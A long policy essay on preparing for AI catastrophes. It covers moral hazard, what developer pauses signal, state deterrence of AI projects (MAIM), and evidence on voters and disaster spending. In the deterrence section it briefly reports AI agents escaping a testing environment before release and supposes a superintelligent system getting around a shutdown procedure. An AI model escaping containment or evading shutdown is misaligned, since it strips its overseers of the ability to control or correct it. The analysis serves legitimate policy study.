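Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears or reduces the consequences of failure. An AI company might release a model sooner if it knows the government has vaccines, emergency teams and a way to shut systems down.

How much preparedness weakens a developer's incentive to be careful depends on who would pay for a disaster. Suppose a developer is worth $300 billion and courts make it pay for the harm its models cause. In a $50 billion accident, preparedness that averts a tenth of the damage saves the developer $5 billion, so it has slightly less reason to be careful. In a $1 trillion catastrophe, the same preparedness saves the developer nothing, because the remaining $900 billion in damage would still bankrupt it. Preparedness therefore adds little moral hazard for the largest disasters, mostly because the developer's incentive to prevent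 them is already weak. Moral hazard is more likely to arise through regulators allowing riskier releases because they think society can cope.

A fairly small change in behavior could cancel the benefit of a weak program. If other protections already stop half of the cases in the illustrative example, a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance each year. A program that averts 10 percent of the loss does no net good if attackers or developers respond in a way that raises this chance to 1.11 percent. A program that averts half of the loss would break even if the chance doubled. But the weaker program also gives attackers and developers little reason to behave differently.

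Some extra risk-taking may also be worthwhile. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should judge AI by its benefits minus the harm from accidents and misuse. On this view, a country that is good at recovering from AI failures could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. It could also reasonably use AI in more places, just as a car with good brakes can go faster. This becomes a problem when a company benefits from taking more risk but the resulting accidents harm other people.

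Ehrlich and Becker's result about market insurance suggests a remedy. The government could pay for part of its preparedness with a fee on developers, and charge less to those whose models and security do well in tests. Public protection funded this way would give developers a reason to be more careful. This would work only if the tests measured the danger reasonably well, because a fee based on poor tests would reward companies for passing them whether or not they had reduced the danger.

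### What a company's pause tells the public

Developer restraint can also lead people to raise their estimate of the underlying risk. Suppose a voter thinks that the annual chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.2 percent and that nobody is doing anything to prevent one. The illustrative program, which would avert 10 percent of a $1 trillion loss, is worth $200 million to her. A leading company then halts training because of something its own model did. She now puts the underlying chance at 2 percent and believes that such pauses prevent half of the cases, which leaves a 1 percent annual risk. The program is now worth $1 billion to her, even though she trusts developers more than before.

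The result depends on which belief changes more. If she came to think that pauses stop 90 percent of cases, her estimate of the underlying danger would have to rise more than tenfold for the program to become more valuable. If she decided that the pause was a publicity exercise, she would have learned little about the danger or about how well pauses work. A quiet internal rule against releasing certain models may reassure the people who hear about it without alarming them, so it seems more likely than a sudden halt to reduce support for preparedness. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger in practice.

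### Deterrence between states over AI

Most of the debate about deterring a dangerous AI project concerns governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what could happen if one state alone were to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. That state might quickly develop weapons that no rival could resist, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The paper argues that rivals would have reason to fear both outcomes, so they would sabotage the project before it was complete. If every state expects this, none should try to gain sole control. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

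Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a model's training and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think states already have the means to do this, because data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. They suggest the clearest trigger for sabotage would be AI systems doing all the research needed to build their successors.

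Critics doubt that a rival could recognize that moment. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while an AI program can advance in small steps that never seem to justify an attack. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China buying chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might count chips and data centers and miss a better algorithm. Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised officials in two US administrations in January 2025 because it needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors.

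Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They answer the demand for a precise threshold better than they answer Arnold, because even a state that is deliberately vague about what it will punish has to know what its rival is doing.

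Even well-timed sabotage might not stop an AI project. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis notes that developers can restart training from a saved copy. He cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the simulated crises he has seen, sabotage slowed both countries but stopped neither. He thinks a delay is too small a penalty to deter a state that expects to win or lose everything, so the threat would have to include broader attacks, with a much higher risk of war. He would prefer an earlier and more visible limit, such as one on making advanced chips or on how much computing power a country can gather in one place.

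Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree here, since they hope only to delay a dangerous project for some years, until states can verify each other's behavior. They argue that many of the critics' fears come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also respond to Wildeford and Delaney's comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that MAIM is meant to disable the project, so it requires neither retaliation nor knowing who carried out the sabotage. This is fair, but sabotage can still provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, which might make China hesitate to carry out a threat of sabotage.

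Some researchers question whether superintelligence would produce such a sudden shift in power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that China is unlikely to lose its great-power status if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly. He thinks the United States and China should promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but he mostly emphasizes resilience, including stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice running essential services when some of their systems have failed.

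If deterrence only delays dangerous projects, it may make preparedness more valuable. A program that takes five years to build would not help with a catastrophe in year three, but it could if sabotage or negotiation delayed the catastrophe until year seven. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow progress rather than end it permanently. In the formula, a delay has the same effect as prevention for the first few years and then stops working, so a government that treated those quiet years as proof of safety would cut its program before the risk returned.

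The two approaches conflict over the protection of data centers. MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, while Mazarr wants to disperse and harden the American AI industry so that nobody can disable it in one attack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. This argument against hardening AI projects doesn't apply to hospital backups, wastewater monitoring or emergency exercises, since none of them protects a state's attempt to build superintelligence.

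### Which AI catastrophes anyone can deter

The threat of punishment works best on a government that has a lot to lose and expects its victims to identify it. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could weaken this threat by imitating another country's methods, which would make attacks harder to trace. Denial may work on criminals who want a ransom. A terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible and expects to die may ignore the threat of punishment, although a ready vaccine could still make a pathogen less attractive. Mazarr expects few of the deliberate attacks to come from great powers, so deterrence between the United States and China would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

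Threats can prevent accidents only by making people more careful, since nobody chooses to have an accident. Jackson relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Jackson expects more such accidents as companies install AI agents in systems that are already complicated. Before the Hugging Face breach, the prospect of a fine might have led OpenAI to build a better testing environment, but threatening China or a criminal group would have made no difference. A promise to delay the model's release would not have been enough either, because the agents escaped before any release.

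The threat of sabotage might deter a government from fully automating AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja regard as a plausible way to lose control of a system. But once a system has escaped, there is no one left to deter, unless the system itself weighs consequences in a way that people can predict. Preparedness may not help much at that stage either. A tested shutdown procedure could contain a fairly weak system, but a superintelligent one might get around it.

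A voter who says deterrence stops 90 percent of catastrophes may therefore be thinking only of attacks. Suppose half of the 2 percent yearly risk in the example comes from deliberate attacks and half from accidents and loss of control. If deterrence stops 90 percent of the attacks and nothing else, the remaining risk is 1.1 percent, and the preparedness program is worth $1.1 billion a year rather than $200 million. If the program averts only 5 percent of the damage from accidents and loss of control, because they are harder to contain, its value drops to $600 million, which would still exceed a cost of $500 million.

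## Election results and disaster spending

A preparedness program can be worth several times its cost and still win no votes for the president who funds it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides the best-known evidence. It compared federal disaster spending in each American county with how the county then voted, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending.

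### How Healy and Malhotra measured the reward

Healy and Malhotra studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost all of the 3,141 US counties. Their spending data came from a Census Bureau record that lists a program code and a county for each federal payment, and they sorted the programs by their descriptions. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. They added up each county's spending over the three years before an election and took figures for property and crop damage from a separate database.

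From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year (in 2008 dollars), and the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent about 1 cent, or 5 cents counting grants to fire departments, which grew quickly after September 11 and were mostly for dealing with terrorism.

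Healy and Malhotra compared each county with its own average over the period, because a Florida county that gets a lot of relief differs from a Nebraska county in many other ways. They also controlled for nationwide changes in the vote each year, such as those caused by a recession, and for the party's share of the vote in the previous election, because presidents send more relief to places that already support them. Each extra percentage point of previous support was associated with 1.8 percent more relief. This favoritism may persist. In *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, Farkas and Kim (2025) found that decisions about floods at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) vary with a county's political alignment with the president.

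After these adjustments, raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party in a county by about 0.77 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote required about $27,000 of relief, which is probably too low. They assume that raising relief by 1 percent wins votes in every county, but in 55 percent of cases the county had received no relief, so a 1 percent increase would add no money and win no votes.

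The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is fairly precise, so noise in the data is unlikely to have obscured a large reward. At the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, the same rise from $1 to $10 per person would gain the president's party only about 0.12 points, less than a sixth of the reward for relief.

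Disaster relief doesn't always help the president's party. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the federal government paid more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, yet the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters remembered the early news coverage of a mishandled response and gave little weight to the money that came later.

### The 15-to-1 estimate

Healy and Malhotra also examined whether the preparedness spending that voters ignored was valuable. They estimated that when this spending rose by 1 percent over two election cycles, disaster damage in the next cycle fell by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so a 1 percent increase, which cost $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million in damage. Each added dollar therefore prevented an estimated $7.37 of damage within a single cycle.

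A levee also protects people in later cycles. Healy and Malhotra assumed that money earns 4 percent interest a year and that preparedness wears out at 6 percent a year, which together reduce the value of the benefit by about a third every four years. The first cycle's $7.37 benefit is worth about $5.00 at the time of the spending, the next cycle's is worth $3.39, and the one after that $2.30. The benefits from all cycles add up to about $15.

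The $15 estimate is very uncertain. The same calculation gives a range of roughly $3 to $27 when applied to the 95 percent confidence interval. It also applies the 0.105 percent reduction to damage nationwide, although only 35 percent of the county observations had any preparedness spending in a given cycle. If the benefit was confined to places that received money, the return was considerably lower. As Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, $15 is an average over projects the government had already chosen, presumably the most urgent ones, so the next project would save less. But the estimate includes only damage to property and crops, so any lives that preparedness saved would raise the return.

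Later papers, including *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short 2024) and *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023), cite the $15 figure without estimating it again, so its frequent use doesn't confirm it. Still, even a return of $3 per dollar would justify more spending. At $15, Healy and Malhotra calculate that an extra dollar per person in the 2000 cycle, about $291 million in all, would have left the country $4.07 billion better off.

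### Why voters might not reward preparedness

Healy and Malhotra conclude that "voters seem interested only in the cure." Gilens and colleagues object that election returns can't show this, because a voter who wants preparedness may never learn that the president paid for it. This is a good objection, and Healy and Malhotra's own data fit it fairly well.

Direct payments to people and businesses were the only type of relief that earned votes, while spending on shared purposes such as clearing debris had no such effect. Voters therefore seem to have rewarded payments they received rather than relief in general. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether homeowners would reward a president for grants to raise their houses above flood level.

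Voters may also fail to notice preparedness. Healy and Malhotra found that even the largest projects did not win votes, but an expensive project can still get no attention, and they had no measure of news coverage. Project Impact, a FEMA program of the late 1990s, is a better guide to what publicity might do. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favorable to them in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed from others in ways the study could not measure.

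Voters may also fail to reward preparedness because a president can leave office before a levee is finished. Healy and Malhotra tested this by looking separately at projects that began and ended within one presidential term, about 45 percent of preparedness spending. They again found no reward, so delay can't be the whole explanation. Voters could still be unsure whether to credit the president, the governor or the county, though governors gained nothing from federal preparedness money either. Voters also didn't reward earlier preparedness when a disaster later put it to use, but this evidence is weaker because in 1996 and 2004 the earlier spending had come from a president of the other party.

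Some voters may suspect that the money will be wasted. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes research by the political scientist Talbot Andrews and colleagues, who found that trust falls when voters know that leaders can personally benefit from the policies they support. Hartmann proposes a milder version of this doubt, in which voters want preparedness but expect it to fail more often than relief does.

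Ignorance and suspicion are at least as good an explanation as a real preference for relief for why voters don't reward preparedness spending. Survey experiments suggest that many voters value preparedness when researchers describe it to them, but politicians may not know this. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but state legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief.

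### Models in which rational voters get too little preparedness

Politicians can underinvest in preventing disaster damage even if voters fully understand the problem. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models voters who know that their leaders spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish anyone who spent more.

This happens because voters can't tell a useful project from a corrupt one. In an example with invented numbers, 20 percent of politicians are corrupt and always build a levee, because they take a share of the contract. The other 80 percent are honest and build one only where the flood risk justifies it, which is half the time. Voters see the levee but can't judge the risk. A politician who builds one has a one-in-three chance of being corrupt, while a politician who builds nothing is certainly honest. Voters therefore do best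 to remove the builders. Honest politicians who want to stay in office then leave necessary levees unbuilt, and voters keep re-electing them.

Healy and Malhotra's estimates of the electoral effect of preparedness spending are slightly negative, as this model would predict, but too close to zero to show that voters punish it.

Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, reach a similar result without assuming corruption. In their model, voters can't see what an official does, so they judge his ability by results. He can either prepare for a crisis or work on something that makes life better in ordinary times, such as faster permits. If a crisis is rare enough, ordinary results will almost certainly decide whether he keeps his job, so he neglects the crisis even when it could be catastrophic. A larger disaster would be far worse for voters but would hardly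 change his incentive, because the most they can do to punish him is remove him from office.

These two models imply different remedies. If voters can't see preparedness, as Fox and Van Weelden assume, then publishing the results of inspections and exercises should help. In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters already see the spending and distrust it, so publicity alone could make things worse, and independent audits would be more useful. A government could do both, since it could also publish the audit findings.

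Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that disasters can change votes even when voters are rational. A flood, for example, might show voters whether the levees their leaders paid for were any good.

### Other elections and other countries

Later studies fairly consistently support the finding about relief. Gasper and Reeves (2011) examined American elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish leaders for severe weather but respond much more strongly to what those leaders do about it. Hartmann reviews similar results from abroad. In India, voters punished politicians less for a disaster if they provided effective relief. After flooding in Germany, the reward for relief lasted several years. Mayors in Colombia seem to have gained votes from private payments but not from public works, which matches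 the American result for direct payments. Brazilian mayors tend to issue drought declarations, which trigger relief payments, before elections.

Fewer of these studies measure preparedness. Among those that do, Cavalcanti's study of droughts in Brazil contradicts Healy and Malhotra most clearly. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on both relief and preparedness, although the reward for relief was larger and held up better under different statistical methods. One possible reason is that droughts recur in the same places, so people there already know that preparedness is useful. Another exception comes from a large American city that flooded badly shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents in a survey thought that government policy had affected how ready their neighborhood was for the flood, and according to Gilens and colleagues, these views were related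 to opposition to the mayor.

Ballot measures test support for preparedness more directly than votes for politicians do, because voters decide on the spending itself. Gilens and colleagues searched for state ballot measures from 1990 to 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. They found twelve, eleven of which state legislatures had put on a general election ballot. Voters approved nine of the eleven, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums in a similar period. At the usual rate, about eight would have passed, so the results show only that preparedness is about as popular as other measures that legislatures propose. Legislatures also choose what to propose and when, and some of these votes took place soon after a disaster. But the sums were large. Texas voters approved $800 million for flood protection, and New Jersey voters approved $400 million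 for dams and flood control.

One of the twelve, California's Proposition 1E of 2006, also shows how a focusing event can prompt action. State officials had warned about weak levees in the Central Valley, but the state took no large-scale action until after Hurricane Katrina. The proposition then proposed $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control and passed with 64 percent of the vote. It won 67 percent in Los Angeles County, where few people would benefit from most of the spending.

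Public attention to disaster protection can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions were different, which explains part of the drop but probably not all of it.

COVID-19 was a much larger focusing event, and its effect seems to have faded more slowly. Gilens and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2021 and again in the fall of 2023. Support for more spending on what they call prevention, which includes preparedness, fell by 6.6 points, and support for more relief spending fell by 3.0 points. Respondents in both surveys put prevention first. However, voters who hold these opinions may still choose a president for other reasons.

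### What changes when the hazard is AI

Much of AI preparedness is national, and Healy and Malhotra's method can't measure whether voters reward a national program. It removes whatever moved the vote everywhere in a given year, leaving only the differences between counties. If every voter had rewarded the president equally for a better-staffed center to test AI models, the method would have found no effect. That they found no reward for local flood control is therefore only weak evidence that voters would ignore an AI testing center.

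The reasons voters don't reward preparedness spending apply to AI better than the estimate does. People notice an AI testing center even less than a levee, and nobody receives a check from it. Voters also can't easily judge how dangerous AI is, and in Gailmard and Patty's model, that kind of uncertainty makes them suspicious. They might wonder about a program that AI companies have asked the government to fund. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, says he thinks a backlash against disaster prevention spending is unlikely if it isn't wasteful, has support from both parties, and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. The House Science Committee's unanimous vote for the US testing center suggests that AI preparedness can win support from both parties. Explaining the avoided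 losses will be harder while the president calls the danger a hoax.

Floods return often enough for people to learn from them. In 95 percent of Healy and Malhotra's observations, the county had suffered at least one event that caused $50,000 of damage in the three years before the election. Local officials can point to the last flood, and the next one can show that a program works. Project Impact received credit for limiting the damage from an earthquake that struck near Seattle in February 2001, the same day the Bush administration canceled the program. An AI program may have no such test for decades, or its first test may be a disaster too large for it to handle. Fox and Van Weelden's model predicts the most neglect in this situation. Even if the risk is as high as Evan Hubinger estimates, a president's reputation will almost certainly depend on other things.

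Healy and Malhotra's 15-to-1 return on disaster preparedness spending doesn't apply to AI catastrophe preparedness. It depends on damage occurring in every election cycle and on defenses wearing out slowly, whereas methods for testing AI models or detecting an AI-assisted attack could become outdated within a year or two. Raising the yearly depreciation rate in their formula from 6 to 30 percent cuts the return on each dollar to about $3, without accounting for the chance that the catastrophe never happens.

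After most disasters, voters can punish a government that failed to prepare. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone or ended democratic government, there would be no election afterward, so a politician who cares only about votes would have no reason to fear blame for it. That politician has more reason to prepare for smaller disasters, which most voters would survive and remember.

Terrorism may be a closer comparison than flooding for attacks that people carry out with AI. The government spent heavily on airport security after September 11, which Healy and Malhotra attribute partly to how visible that security is. They suggest that the government may have spent too much. A frightening AI attack could similarly lead Congress to fund a shutdown switch that everyone understands and neglect offline copies of hospital records. Terrorism would also be a better case for studying crowding out, because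 governments can try to deter attackers but not floods.

The election results are most useful for predicting the politics of repeated cyberattacks on local services. If criminals used AI to shut down hospitals in several counties every year, the attacks would have victims in particular places, and voters could learn from earlier ones. A president would have a clear incentive to send the hospitals money after an attack, but much less incentive to pay for backups beforehand.

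## Survey experiments on what changes support for preparedness

Survey experiments can separate voters who don't want a levee from voters who never heard about it, because researchers control what each respondent reads before answering. The results suggest that lack of awareness is a larger problem than opposition. Other experiments test whether private action crowds out support for government action, and in some of them that support fell sharply when people learned that companies were already working on the problem.

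### Dividing money between preparedness and relief

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans how they would divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent who received no further information gave $48 million to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino calculate that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, a ratio that would give preparedness about $3 million of the $100 million.

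Bechtel and Mannino emphasize that $48 million is less than half of $100 million, and they try to explain why the public opposes preparedness. Gilens and colleagues interpret the same figure as evidence of support, because it is far more than preparedness actually receives. The interpretation by Gilens and colleagues is more convincing, because a government that followed the median respondent would move about $45 million of every $100 million from relief to preparedness.

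In their own survey of 2,932 American adults in 2021, Gilens and colleagues found even stronger support. They described relief as money the government spends after a disaster, and prevention as money it spends "ahead to prevent a future disaster," a description that also covers preparedness. Asked which should come first, 69 percent of respondents chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. The researchers warned respondents that more spending might require higher taxes, but 29 percent still wanted "much more" spending on prevention, compared with 22 percent for relief.

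Part of the gap between these two surveys probably comes from the wording. If the government is "preparing for" a flood, the flood will still happen and its victims will need help, so it makes sense to keep half of the money for relief. If the government can "prevent" the disaster, there may be no victims. A survey about AI would have the same problem. Many people who say they want the government to prevent an AI catastrophe may be thinking of rules that stop companies from building dangerous systems, so their answers would be weak evidence of whether they want to pay for offline hospital records.

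People may also endorse whatever a survey mentions. To check this, Gilens and colleagues asked respondents what came to mind when they thought about disaster spending, before bringing up prevention or relief. About 30 percent mentioned prevention and 33 percent mentioned relief. Those who had mentioned prevention later gave it about 10 points more support on a 100-point scale than those who had not. Many respondents therefore seem to have held the preference before the survey began.

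Gilens and colleagues repeated part of the survey with 2,104 people in 2023, this time asking some only about natural disasters and others only about public health disasters. Support for spending on prevention was nearly the same for both. This is a modest reason to expect support to extend to a new hazard, although Americans have lived through floods and epidemics and no AI catastrophe has happened yet.

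### Experience of disasters and information about preparedness

Bechtel and Mannino tested whether people who have been through a disaster want more preparedness. They asked respondents whether a natural disaster had affected anyone in their household over the past ten years, for example through an evacuation, an injury, a closed school or a financial loss. They also matched each respondent's county to records of disaster injuries and economic damage, since people may forget or exaggerate what happened to them.

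Neither measure predicted how people divided the money. The most affected third of respondents gave preparedness only $0.6 million more than the least affected third, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $1.3 million less to $2.5 million more. People who thought a future disaster in their county was likely did not give preparedness more money either.

Bechtel and Mannino also asked about a local dam, without making respondents take money from relief to pay for it. A forced choice between preparedness and relief would miss that a flood victim might want more of both. People with more disaster experience were still no more supportive of the dam. Patience predicted the answers better than experience did. The most patient respondents gave preparedness about $2 million more than the least patient and rated the dam 6 to 7 points higher on a 100-point scale.

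These comparisons don't rule out that a focusing event changes opinion across the whole country. Almost every American saw Hurricane Katrina on television, so if the storm made people everywhere more willing to pay for levees, comparing its victims with everyone else would not detect the change. The results do give reason to doubt that an AI attack on hospitals would change its victims' views much more than those of people who saw it on the news.

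Information had a clearer effect. Bechtel and Mannino randomly chose some respondents to read that, according to experts, preparedness strongly reduces damage. These respondents also read claims that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and that preparedness costs much less than relief. They gave preparedness $49.7 million on average, compared with $44.4 million among those who read only a general introduction. The difference of $5.3 million, or about 12 percent, is more than twice the largest plausible effect of personal experience in the same survey.

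A separate group read about what relief can do, such as provide medical and financial help. This had no measurable effect, which suggests that people already understood relief but did not know how well preparedness can work. The information about preparedness had a larger effect on people who were less willing to pay for environmental protection, who gave preparedness an extra $7.6 million, than on people who were more willing, who gave an extra $3.1 million. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally.

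The treatment combined an appeal to experts, a vivid example and a direct statement that preparedness is the better deal, so we can't tell which part worked. Some respondents may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. An honest version of this text for AI would probably have to use a past cyberattack and compare the losses of hospitals that had good backups with the losses of those that didn't.

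Price had only a small effect on support for preparedness in an experiment by Bechtel and Mannino. Respondents read that a dam would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million, and that the river flooded once every ten years. The researchers randomly set the cost of the dam at $14 million, $8 million or $2 million. Average support was 62.9 points out of 100 at the highest price, 64.6 at the middle price and 67.6 at the lowest. Cutting the price from $14 million to $2 million increased the damage prevented in a single flood from $1.43 to $10 per dollar spent, but it raised support by less than 5 points.

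Cutting the price therefore raises support a little, but these answers are a poor measure of how many dollars people would pay. If people barely distinguish between $2 million and $14 million for a dam, they are unlikely to distinguish between $20 million and $100 million for a center that tests AI models, although the larger sum could pay for a very different program.

Moral values may also influence support. In an online survey, *The Moral Foundations of Preparedness* (2024) found that people who put more weight on care and fairness were more supportive of federal preparedness spending, and those who put more weight on loyalty to their own group supported larger amounts. Researchers can't assign people their values at random, so the survey doesn't show that a patriotic campaign would raise the budget.

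### What legislators believe about voters

*Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* found that state legislators wrongly think voters care more about relief than preparedness. Governments may underspend on preparedness partly for this reason. In that study, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor told members of the public how much their state spent on preparedness and relief, how this compared with the national average, and how much damage past disasters had done. According to Gilens and colleagues, the average respondent then wanted the state to spend about six times as much on each.

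The 2035 Initiative's research summary, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that information about a state's past disaster costs can raise support for preparedness spending even without a forecast of future losses. This fits Bechtel and Mannino's results fairly well. People whose basements flood learn little about what floods cost the whole state, or how much of that cost the state could have avoided.

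Correcting legislators' beliefs about voters might help, but would probably not remove all of their bias toward relief. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that legislators respond to what they think voters want, but are still more willing to spend on relief than on preparedness. Gilens's co-author Nicholas Short told Georgia Tech that officials who assume voters won't reward them for spending in this area "are wrong," and urged state and local officials to invest more as the federal government hands them responsibility for disasters.

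### Support for a candidate who prepares

Short's confidence rests partly on an experiment about a hypothetical governor running for re-election. Gilens and colleagues asked each respondent to rate four versions of the governor: one who had increased spending on prevention and one who had not, and one who had increased spending on relief and one who had not. They told respondents that the governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programs to do it.

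Increasing prevention spending improved the governor's rating 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending did. The share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief. Healy and Malhotra found the opposite in real elections. The most likely reason is that every respondent knew what the governor had done, while few voters know which president paid for their levee.

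A real campaign would still produce a smaller effect. The hypothetical governors had no opponents or parties, although the researchers told each respondent whether to imagine having voted for the governor before, as a stand-in for party loyalty and everything else that affects a vote. Respondents also seem to have reached this question after judging nineteen arguments about disaster spending, so the subject was on their minds, as it rarely is on election day. The result held when the researchers counted only the first governor each person rated, so it did not come from comparing the four.

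Ratings of those nineteen arguments provide some evidence on whether voters distrust preparedness, as they do in Gailmard and Patty's model. One argument for putting relief first was that it is less open to corruption. Respondents rated this argument between a fair and a good reason, below several other arguments for relief. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government still wanted to put prevention first, so any distrust of preparedness was not strong enough in this survey to reverse people's priorities.

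Support also held up fairly well against opposing arguments. Support for putting prevention first averaged 80 on a 100-point scale among people who had read only the case for prevention, and 72 among those who had also read the case for relief. In a debate about AI, however, opponents of preparedness would usually argue that the catastrophe will not happen, rather than call for more relief. That argument is harder to answer without past disasters to point to.

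### Promises by companies

Developer restraint is a form of self-regulation, and companies in other industries have long used self-regulation to discourage stricter laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether this works by running experiments with voters, government officials and environmental activists, whom they reached with help from the conservation group Audubon.

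Participants first said how strongly they supported a strict environmental rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. They then read about a voluntary program and answered again. The program was either strong (companies promised to use 70 percent recycled plastic) or weak (30 percent), and either all companies in the industry joined or only half did.

Even a fairly modest voluntary program made all three groups less interested in strict regulation. Malhotra and colleagues (2019) then simulated policy contests between supporters and opponents of regulation. Supporters won 68 percent of the contests when companies did nothing, 16 percent when every company joined a weak program, and 4 percent when every company joined a strong one. The weak program reduced supporters' wins by about four-fifths as much as the strong one did. Programs that covered only half of the industry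 had much less effect.

Malhotra suggests that people care most about how many companies take part because a program that covers the whole industry looks like a real substitute for a law. If so, AI companies would have an incentive to agree on an undemanding promise that all of them can sign. Promises from one or two companies, such as those Altman and Amodei made to the Security Council, would probably reduce demand for regulation much less than a pledge from every developer. Such a pledge could not easily cover foreign companies or everyone who modifies a downloadable model, but voters may not notice these gaps.

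The size of the effect may be specific to this design. Participants answered the same question before and after they read about the program, so they could easily see what the researchers were testing. Some may have changed their answers because that seemed appropriate, and others may have repeated their first answer to look consistent. The simulated contests also turn moderate changes in opinion into large changes in who wins, so the fall from 68 to 4 percent does not mean that 64 percent of people changed their minds.

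Regulation and preparedness also differ in how far a company's voluntary action can replace them. A packaging ban and a voluntary recycling program serve the same purpose, so having one makes the other less necessary. Similarly, an AI company's promise not to release dangerous models does part of the job of a law forbidding their release. But the promise doesn't help a hospital once an attack has started. Among voters who understand this, the promise should reduce support for preparedness less than support for regulation, though support for preparedness should still fall somewhat if they believe the promise makes an attack less likely.

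*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* points out that self-regulation can be cheaper to run than government rules, so crowding them out may sometimes be better for society. This depends on companies keeping their promises. Malhotra proposes that outside bodies audit those promises and publish what they find, which would at least help voters respond to a program's quality as well as to the number of companies in it.

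### People who feel they have done enough

People's own actions can also reduce their support for government action. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan began a national campaign to save electricity. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) describes how the political scientist Seth Werfel used the campaign to survey about 12,000 people in Japan on a tax increase on carbon emissions. Half of them received a checklist to mark the ways they saved energy. This group was about 13 percent less likely to support the tax than people who received no checklist.

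Werfel argues that the checklist made people feel they had done their part. People who completed it were more likely to say that individual actions mattered more than the government's, and that saving energy should not be a top national priority. He later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes showed the largest increase in opposition to government action compared with their earlier answers. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect.

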